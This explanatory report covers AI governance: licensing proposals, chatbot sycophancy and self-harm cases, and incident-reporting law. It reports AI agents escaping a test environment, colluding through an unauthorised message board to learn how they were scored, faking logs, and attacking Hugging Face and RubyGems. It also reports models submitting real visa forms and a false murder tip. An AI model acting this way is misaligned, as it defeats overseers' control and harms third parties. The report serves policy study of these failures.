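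Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, reports that the state would use the shutdown power if a company refused to contain a system. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

All of this is still a proposal. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. California would have a licence if the law barred developers from releasing a model that fails its tests, but only a disclosure rule if it just required them to publish the result.

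Unlike China's registration, independent testing during training would cover risks that arise before a model is released. Guha and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by OpenAI researchers and others to license the development of frontier models as well as their release, because somebody might steal a model before its release, or its developer might use it without releasing it widely.

The shutdown power and the cap are the parts best suited to unlisted hazards, because officials could use either without having predicted the failure. A shutdown order would work much like the suspension of Cruise's driverless permits, although it could not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded. The cap would restrict an activity that may produce new hazards faster than anyone can find them. It is unclear how strict the cap would be, because the governor's summary refers to a power to cap,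 while Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI describes it as a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Federal proposals

Federal licensing has had support from both parties and part of the industry since 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed it to a Senate committee. Guha and colleagues describe two plans from that year. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk situations. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required a licence for dominant platforms, including generative AI companies, with dominance based on number of users and sales.

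Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. Models would not have to pass the tests, so the bill would not create a licensing system. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

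None of these plans has become law. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese research centre, reports that the US government finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models in August 2026. It also reports that the White House said Chinese models with downloadable weights do not have to undergo the American safety tests. In September OpenAI again urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

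### Objections to licensing

Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a licensing test for general-purpose models. Crash tests for cars work because they imitate real crashes, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. The licensing authority would also have to decide how large an update must be before the developer has to apply again. Requiring a safety case would partly solve the problem of writing tests, since the developer has to propose the tests and defend them. But the authority must still judge that defence, and without an agreed standard, two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether it is good enough.

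Critics of licensing also question whether a government could handle the number of models, since the Hugging Face platform already held more than 120,000 in 2023. Supporters usually reply that only the largest models should need a licence. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. But any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Guha and colleagues note that when the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just under the limit. Small models also keep improving, so a threshold based on size would exempt increasingly dangerous models over time. And an American licensing requirement cannot stop a developer abroad from publishing a model on the internet.

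Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford the paperwork and a start-up may not. Critics pointed out that OpenAI would have met the rule Altman was asking for more easily than its smaller rivals. Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts start-ups. This is a good answer for SB 53 but a weaker one for California's new proposals, which include baseline standards for all AI developers. The effect on start-ups will depend largely on how demanding those standards are.

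Another worry is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The few people who understand frontier models well move between government, research and the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write both the essay by Guha and colleagues and *Trust but Verify*. He has since joined Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer, and in November he welcomed California's recommendations on the company's behalf. None of this is improper, but a licensing authority would have to recruit from the same small group.

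Private auditors face similar pressure. Rif Saurous of the non-profit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. Under the November recommendations, the state would therefore license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself.

Good evidence for assigning auditors comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited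 cut pollution. However, a second inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit, while AI auditors have no such limit for most hazards. The same reforms could therefore make AI auditors more independent without making them much better at finding unexpected hazards.

### How much prior approval can do

A licence based on safety cases, like drug approval, would cover far more risks than a fixed list such as China's 31, but no country seems to have tried one for frontier models. SB 813 has the broadest wording of the laws described here but the weakest legal force.

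Registration in China may well have led to the detection of many hazards before release, but outsiders cannot count them because refusals are not published. California could avoid this problem by publishing the reasons whenever a model failed. Researchers would then learn which hazards the tests catch, although those the tests miss would still be discovered only once models were in use.

The Chinese authorities can respond by keeping a service off the market or removing it, and in the 2026 campaign they acted against thousands of products. California cannot yet order the shutdown of a frontier model. If it gains that power, it will have to decide what happens to the hospitals and businesses that rely on a model it shuts down.

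Delay is the most visible drawback. Filing takes companies in Beijing an average of two months, according to a February 2026 city press conference reported in GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That seems tolerable, and China has added about 500 services since the start of the year. A ten-month review, which is usual for a new drug at the FDA, would be much harder to apply to frontier models because a developer might replace the model before the review ended.

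## Chatbots and self-harm: a hazard found after release

American AI companies can release or change a chatbot without asking permission, so much of the evidence about how chatbots affect vulnerable people comes from public use. A chatbot may flatter users into trusting bad ideas, agree with the delusions of someone losing touch with reality, or respond badly to someone thinking about suicide. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

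Anthropic's researchers had measured sycophancy in language models by the end of 2022. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of talking with a chatbot about climate change on the app Chai. That August the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial whether chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters.

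By 2025 this gap was known, but nobody knew how common the harm was. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of them would have become ill or died by suicide anyway, so a handful of cases could not show what the chatbots had contributed.

### What the developers were tracking

Many frontier developers publish safety frameworks, in which they name the severe dangers they test for and promise safeguards if a model becomes too capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act autonomously. It described the list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to search continuously for "unknown unknowns".

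Persuasion came closest to the chatbot hazard, but the framework measured it by how well a model could sway people in general. A model reached the highest level if it could convince "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in one user in a thousand would have been far below that level.

OpenAI then dropped persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025. The new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable". Delusions that develop over weeks in scattered individuals hardly fit that description. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion in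 other ways, including its published rules for model behavior (the Model Spec) and limits on political campaigning.

In another criticism reported by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given some extra training. The ChatGPT update that caused trouble nine days later was a retrained version of an existing model, so the framework probably did not require tests of it.

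Other developers had similar lists. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises Google DeepMind's rules at the time as covering misuse and models that deceive their developers. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation", but it classes this as misuse, meaning that somebody deliberately uses a model to manipulate people. That does not cover a chatbot that worsens its own user's delusions without anybody intending it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluator METR, lists the dangers covered by twelve developers' frameworks as of December 2025, and harm to users' mental health is not among them. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, is not one of the twelve.

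Companies wrote these frameworks for catastrophes, and OpenAI tested its models' answers about suicide separately. But under these frameworks, a company commits to holding back a model that fails, and OpenAI later admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized".

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT for most users in early 2025. OpenAI regularly retrained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training process strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

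The update did well on nearly everything OpenAI measured. Automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation generally looked good. The update presumably passed the safety tests, since failing them could have blocked the launch. Those tests included questions about suicide and health, but mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

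Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. The company had discussed sycophancy for some time and discouraged it in its Model Spec. Some of its researchers were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had yet produced a test that an update had to pass. OpenAI launched the update because its metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease.

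The A/B test was a poor check because people tend to like being flattered. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs or judgement. A larger trial would have had the same problem. Small trials also include very few of the people most at risk. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven.

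OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, including one in which ChatGPT congratulated someone for giving up their medication. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

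OpenAI then added a sycophancy test to its launch process, which helps only against that failure. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, which could help against hazards that nobody has named. OpenAI did not say how strong those impressions would have to be. It planned to let volunteers try some models before launch and to announce even small updates.

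### How many users are at risk

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. The last column below converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of users, based on the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
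|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, checked them with clinicians, and used them to look for matches in real traffic.

Conversations this rare are hard to count. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag about 1,000. The estimate would be 0.16%, more than double the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its numbers may change materially as its methods improve.

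The estimates also cannot show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many users who do. As with a new medicine, testing for harm would require comparing similar people who do and do not use ChatGPT, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

OpenAI also estimated that its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its guidelines in these areas. In one set of difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. The starting score was low partly because OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

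Some outside evidence also suggests an improvement. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. The newer ChatGPT model and Claude tried to calm the conversation, while xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini encouraged the delusions.

There seem to be no later estimates of how many users are affected. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported over 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates. If the rates had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

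### Monitoring conversations without a list

For OpenAI's estimates, someone had to decide in advance what to count. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had thought to look for in Claude's conversations. The tool works in four steps.

1. A model summarises each conversation, usually by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
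2. Another model converts each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It starts with *k* centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. A model writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups under broader headings, so that staff can browse them.

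Staff choose the number of groups, which can run into the thousands, but do not have to choose their subjects. A large group with an odd title may be the first sign of a new hazard.

Clio normally discards groups with too few users, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. In a check of 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. But the protection can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from a local copy of Clio.

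To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, covering the kind of material that matters most for safety, such as illegal drugs and extremism, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the difference to Claude's reluctance to write realistic harmful examples.

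Clio did find things nobody had specifically looked for. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety filters were flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, while often missing translations of sexually explicit text. For investigations like these, Anthropic switches off some privacy protections and lets a few authorised employees trace the results to individual accounts.

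The method is cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, but it misses rare events because one terrible conversation does not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and the same must be true of a single user in a suicidal crisis.

Anthropic does not seem to have discovered the problem of delusions through Clio either. In June 2025 it used Clio to study emotional conversations, 2.9% of the total, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). Anthropic mentioned delusional thinking as a concern but did not examine whether Claude reinforced it. Sharma and colleagues later used Clio to examine this in 1.5 million conversations, but by then newspapers had been reporting such cases for months and the researchers knew what to search for.

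The researchers found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worst cases, Claude answered elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Some users adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, but different people may have been sending feedback.

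Outsiders can rarely check such findings because companies hold the conversation records. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions run their own studies with Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, though no law required it to.

### What the lawsuits brought to light

Families had records that no outside researcher could get. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she accused them of negligence and supplying a defective product, among other claims. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech.

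In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to treat the chatbots' output as speech at that stage, and let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. Garcia therefore didn't need a law about chatbots to bring the case. But the ruling decided only that the case could continue, and no jury heard it. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. By then Character Technologies had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

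Settlements compensate families sooner but keep evidence out of public view. A trial would probably have shown what the company knew about its young users and when.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* quotes months of conversations and alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. If this is right, OpenAI could detect the danger to him but had no procedure for acting on it. Raine died before the sycophantic update came out, so withdrawing that update cannot have fixed whatever went wrong in his case.

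On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Tests of short exchanges would miss this failure, and OpenAI later built a set of long test conversations to check for it. The company introduced parental controls in September. In its formal reply in November, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had misused the product in ways the company could not have foreseen.

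In February 2026 OpenAI said that a court had coordinated some of these cases in a single California proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. No court seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a death.

State governments have also sued, starting with Florida in June 2026. On 14 October eight more states each sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and of misleading consumers about its safety. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these share human values, though this demand has little to do with self-harm among teenagers.

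These suits rely on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from deceiving their customers about any danger, listed or not. The approach has worked before. Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

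Legal complaints are a biased source, since lawyers choose the worst passages from the worst cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them, many from a support group. Records like these can show how a delusion develops, but not how common such delusions are.

### The laws that named the hazard

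New York acted first, with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in May 2025. It requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

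California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October, requires companies to have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from those users. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

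From July 2027, companies must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. This is a modest form of post-market surveillance, but as with crash reports, a high count may partly reflect good detection.

Both laws cover suicide and self-harm, but neither mentions delusions or flattery. A chatbot that convinced a user that people were conspiring against him, without any talk of self-harm, could comply with both. The main American laws on companion chatbots therefore still do not address the failure that made OpenAI withdraw its update.

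| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | *La Libre* reports the death of a Belgian chatbot user |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III dies |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework |
| 24–29 April 2025 | OpenAI releases and withdraws the GPT-4o update |
| 9 May 2025 | New York's law is signed |
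| 21 May 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| 13 October 2025 | SB 243 is signed |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its estimates |
| 5 November 2025 | New York's law takes effect |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |
| January 2026 | Character Technologies and Google agree to settle |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
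| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI |

### How well the tools worked

General legal duties covered this hazard best. Product liability and consumer protection law applied to chatbots before any legislator had written about them, at least well enough for Garcia's case to go forward. But consumer protection law depends partly on what a company told its customers, so a company that made no promises about safety would be harder to sue under it.

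OpenAI took about three days to recognise that a model was flattering all its users, a fault that was obvious to everyone. Harm to individuals took much longer to become public. Setzer's mother sued nearly eight months after his death, and Raine's parents sued more than four months after their son's.

The companies acted before lawmakers did in most respects, though often under pressure from a lawsuit or bad publicity. New York passed its law more than two years after the report from Belgium, and the law took effect six months later.

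Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, since a company has to analyse intimate conversations to find the dangerous ones. If it alerts parents or the police, some alarms will be false. A company that fears lawsuits might also make its chatbot end any conversation that touches on suicide, which could leave a lonely person with nobody to talk to. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens, or how many people sought help because a chatbot told them to.

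## The attack on Hugging Face and the duty to report incidents

Most of what outsiders know about chatbots and self-harm comes from lawsuits and from figures that companies chose to publish. A duty to report incidents should bring such information to an authority sooner. By the summer of 2026, California and the European Union had both imposed this duty on developers of frontier models. In July, an attack by OpenAI's AI agents tested both laws.

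### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents running on those models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI that November, says the attack lasted about two and a half days. It adds that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

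OpenAI then told the public and the EU's AI Office about the attack, and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. METR's August 2026 report found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

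METR's report is a good source on the agents but a poor one on OpenAI, because the investigators worked under tight limits. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failure. They could also look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) describes agents running commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July.

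### The attack under each law

California's SB 53, as published by CounselStack, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four categories of critical safety incident. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours.

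Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these incidents by four outcomes, and the European Commission has added a fifth in its guidelines.

| Rule | What must have happened | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, first category | Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, causing death or injury | No known injury |
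| SB 53, second category | Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No known harm near that scale |
| SB 53, third category | Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Control lost, no known injury |
| SB 53, fourth category | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |
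| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | Same result, but neither law applies until January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, first outcome | Death or serious harm to health | None known |
| EU AI Act, second outcome | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None known |
| EU AI Act, third outcome | Violation of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | Possible only if, for example, personal data leaked |
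| EU AI Act, fourth outcome | Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful |
| Commission guidelines | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, but the guidelines are not binding |

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. He was clearly right about the first three categories, but the fourth is less clear than he suggested. Agents that fake their logs deceive whoever reads the logs, and it is hard to argue that a test of hacking skill was designed to elicit that deception. The question would then be whether the attack showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents coordinated a cyberattack for more than two days before their developer found out, which seems decent evidence that it did.

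The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every security breach. That is a fair reading of the law, but it shows how little the first three categories add. If a model killed somebody, the authorities would usually hear of it without a report from the developer. They are much less likely to hear of a loss of control that hurt nobody.

### Doubts about the European duty

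By July 2025, only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But the EU borrowed its definition of a serious incident from another part of the Act. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents. The definition therefore covers the malfunction of an AI "system", whereas Article 55 is about models.

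A model is only one component of a system, so a lawyer could argue that a failure during a test of the model does not count. That argument is weak here, because an agent with tools and a task is a system in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the attack led to one of the four outcomes. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably leaves the attack out. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report it but that developers might not have to report future incidents.

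Developers who sign the voluntary Code of Practice accept firmer deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The first report can be incomplete as long as the developer records what is missing. It should include any data on near misses that seem connected to the incident, but developers do not have to report a near miss on its own.

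It is also unclear whether the duty covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang Ying argues in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu that this may exempt the kind of experimental model that attacked Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is exempt. The Commission's guidelines partly support Andrš, because they treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model. If OpenAI's experimental versions came from the same initial run as a product already on sale, the duty probably applied.

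OpenAI avoided the question by telling the AI Office anyway. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in late November.

American federal law has no equivalent duty. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, list the general rules that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to tell the public if the behaviour causes no such incident or breach.

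### Incidents that came out some other way

On 11 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems staff noticed and stopped accepting new accounts. They apparently did not learn whose agents these were until September, when Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) traced them to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. The agents had tried to steal users' access keys, but the researchers could not tell whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI said it was looking into the report, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*.

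The evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems is circumstantial but fairly strong. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds it most telling that the agents worked much like others that had misused wiki websites and that OpenAI had confirmed were its own. Willison adds that if OpenAI really had not told RubyGems, either it could not find the attack in its own records or it found the attack and did not disclose it. A stricter reporting law would help only in the second case.

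*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real visa application on the State Department's website and submitted it. It did this 20 times. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had hacked its systems.

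The delays varied greatly:

| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it | When the affected party or the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 11 May | RubyGems noticed the attack; outside researchers named OpenAI | After four months |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, in late September | State Department told on 8 October |
| False murder tip | July | Anthropic, in late September | Police told in early October |
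| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | OpenAI made the attack public that month |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 2026 | OpenAI | Government told a month after OpenAI's discovery |
| Three companies hacked by Google's Gemini in an outside laboratory's test | 2026 | Not stated publicly | Public told after nearly two months |

In the Australian case, OpenAI sent its warning to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google told the public about the Gemini incident only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

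There are probably many more incidents than those publicly known. California's complaint claims that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The company's main public disclosure, in September, contained six reports (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (Associated Press, 2026) says they included models that acted without authorisation or evaded oversight. With Hugging Face, RubyGems, the wikis and the Australian portal, that makes about ten publicly known cases, or one for every eight that OpenAI is said to have admitted. The comparison is rough, since one report may cover several episodes and many of the 80 may have been trivial. OpenAI could clear this up by describing them, but the complaint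 alleges that it refused to give the state detailed information about the full set.

### Repairs, tested on these incidents

An obvious fix is to drop the requirement of harm and use a trigger that anyone can check, such as an agent entering a computer system outside its test without permission. Collisions serve much the same purpose in driverless-car reporting. This trigger would have covered the incidents at Hugging Face, the Australian portal and the three companies that Gemini hacked.

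Legislators had already written something similar. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request or its technical controls failed critically. So did the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before a deal with the governor brought it closer to California's law. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, but SB 1047 and that version of the RAISE Act also required the event to demonstrate an increased risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could still have disputed that the attack qualified.

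A trigger based on unauthorised entry would have missed the visa applications and the false murder tip, because both were submitted through channels open to the public. Legislators could extend the trigger to every unauthorised act outside the test environment, but then a single stray email would require a report. A list of observable triggers is still a list of hazards, and someone writing one in August, with Hugging Face in mind, would probably not have thought of visa forms.

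GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, starts with near misses. The best argument for requiring companies to report them is the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May. If OpenAI had been required to report it, the state could have asked questions two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" later signs that its agents had escaped. A duty to report near misses would help more if staff ignored those signs than if they never saw them. GovAI also wants reporting rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove the doubt in Europe about whether the rules apply to unreleased models.

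A catch-all clause could cover unforeseen incidents by requiring developers to report anything they believe is similarly serious. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", so it could hardly have claimed afterwards that the event was minor. But such a clause relies on the judgement of the company with the most to lose from reporting. In the Australian case, OpenAI chose to finish its investigation before telling the people affected, and it might have used the same reasoning to delay a report to a regulator. The clause would work better if it covered whatever a careful developer *should* consider serious, though this would lead to more arguments in court.

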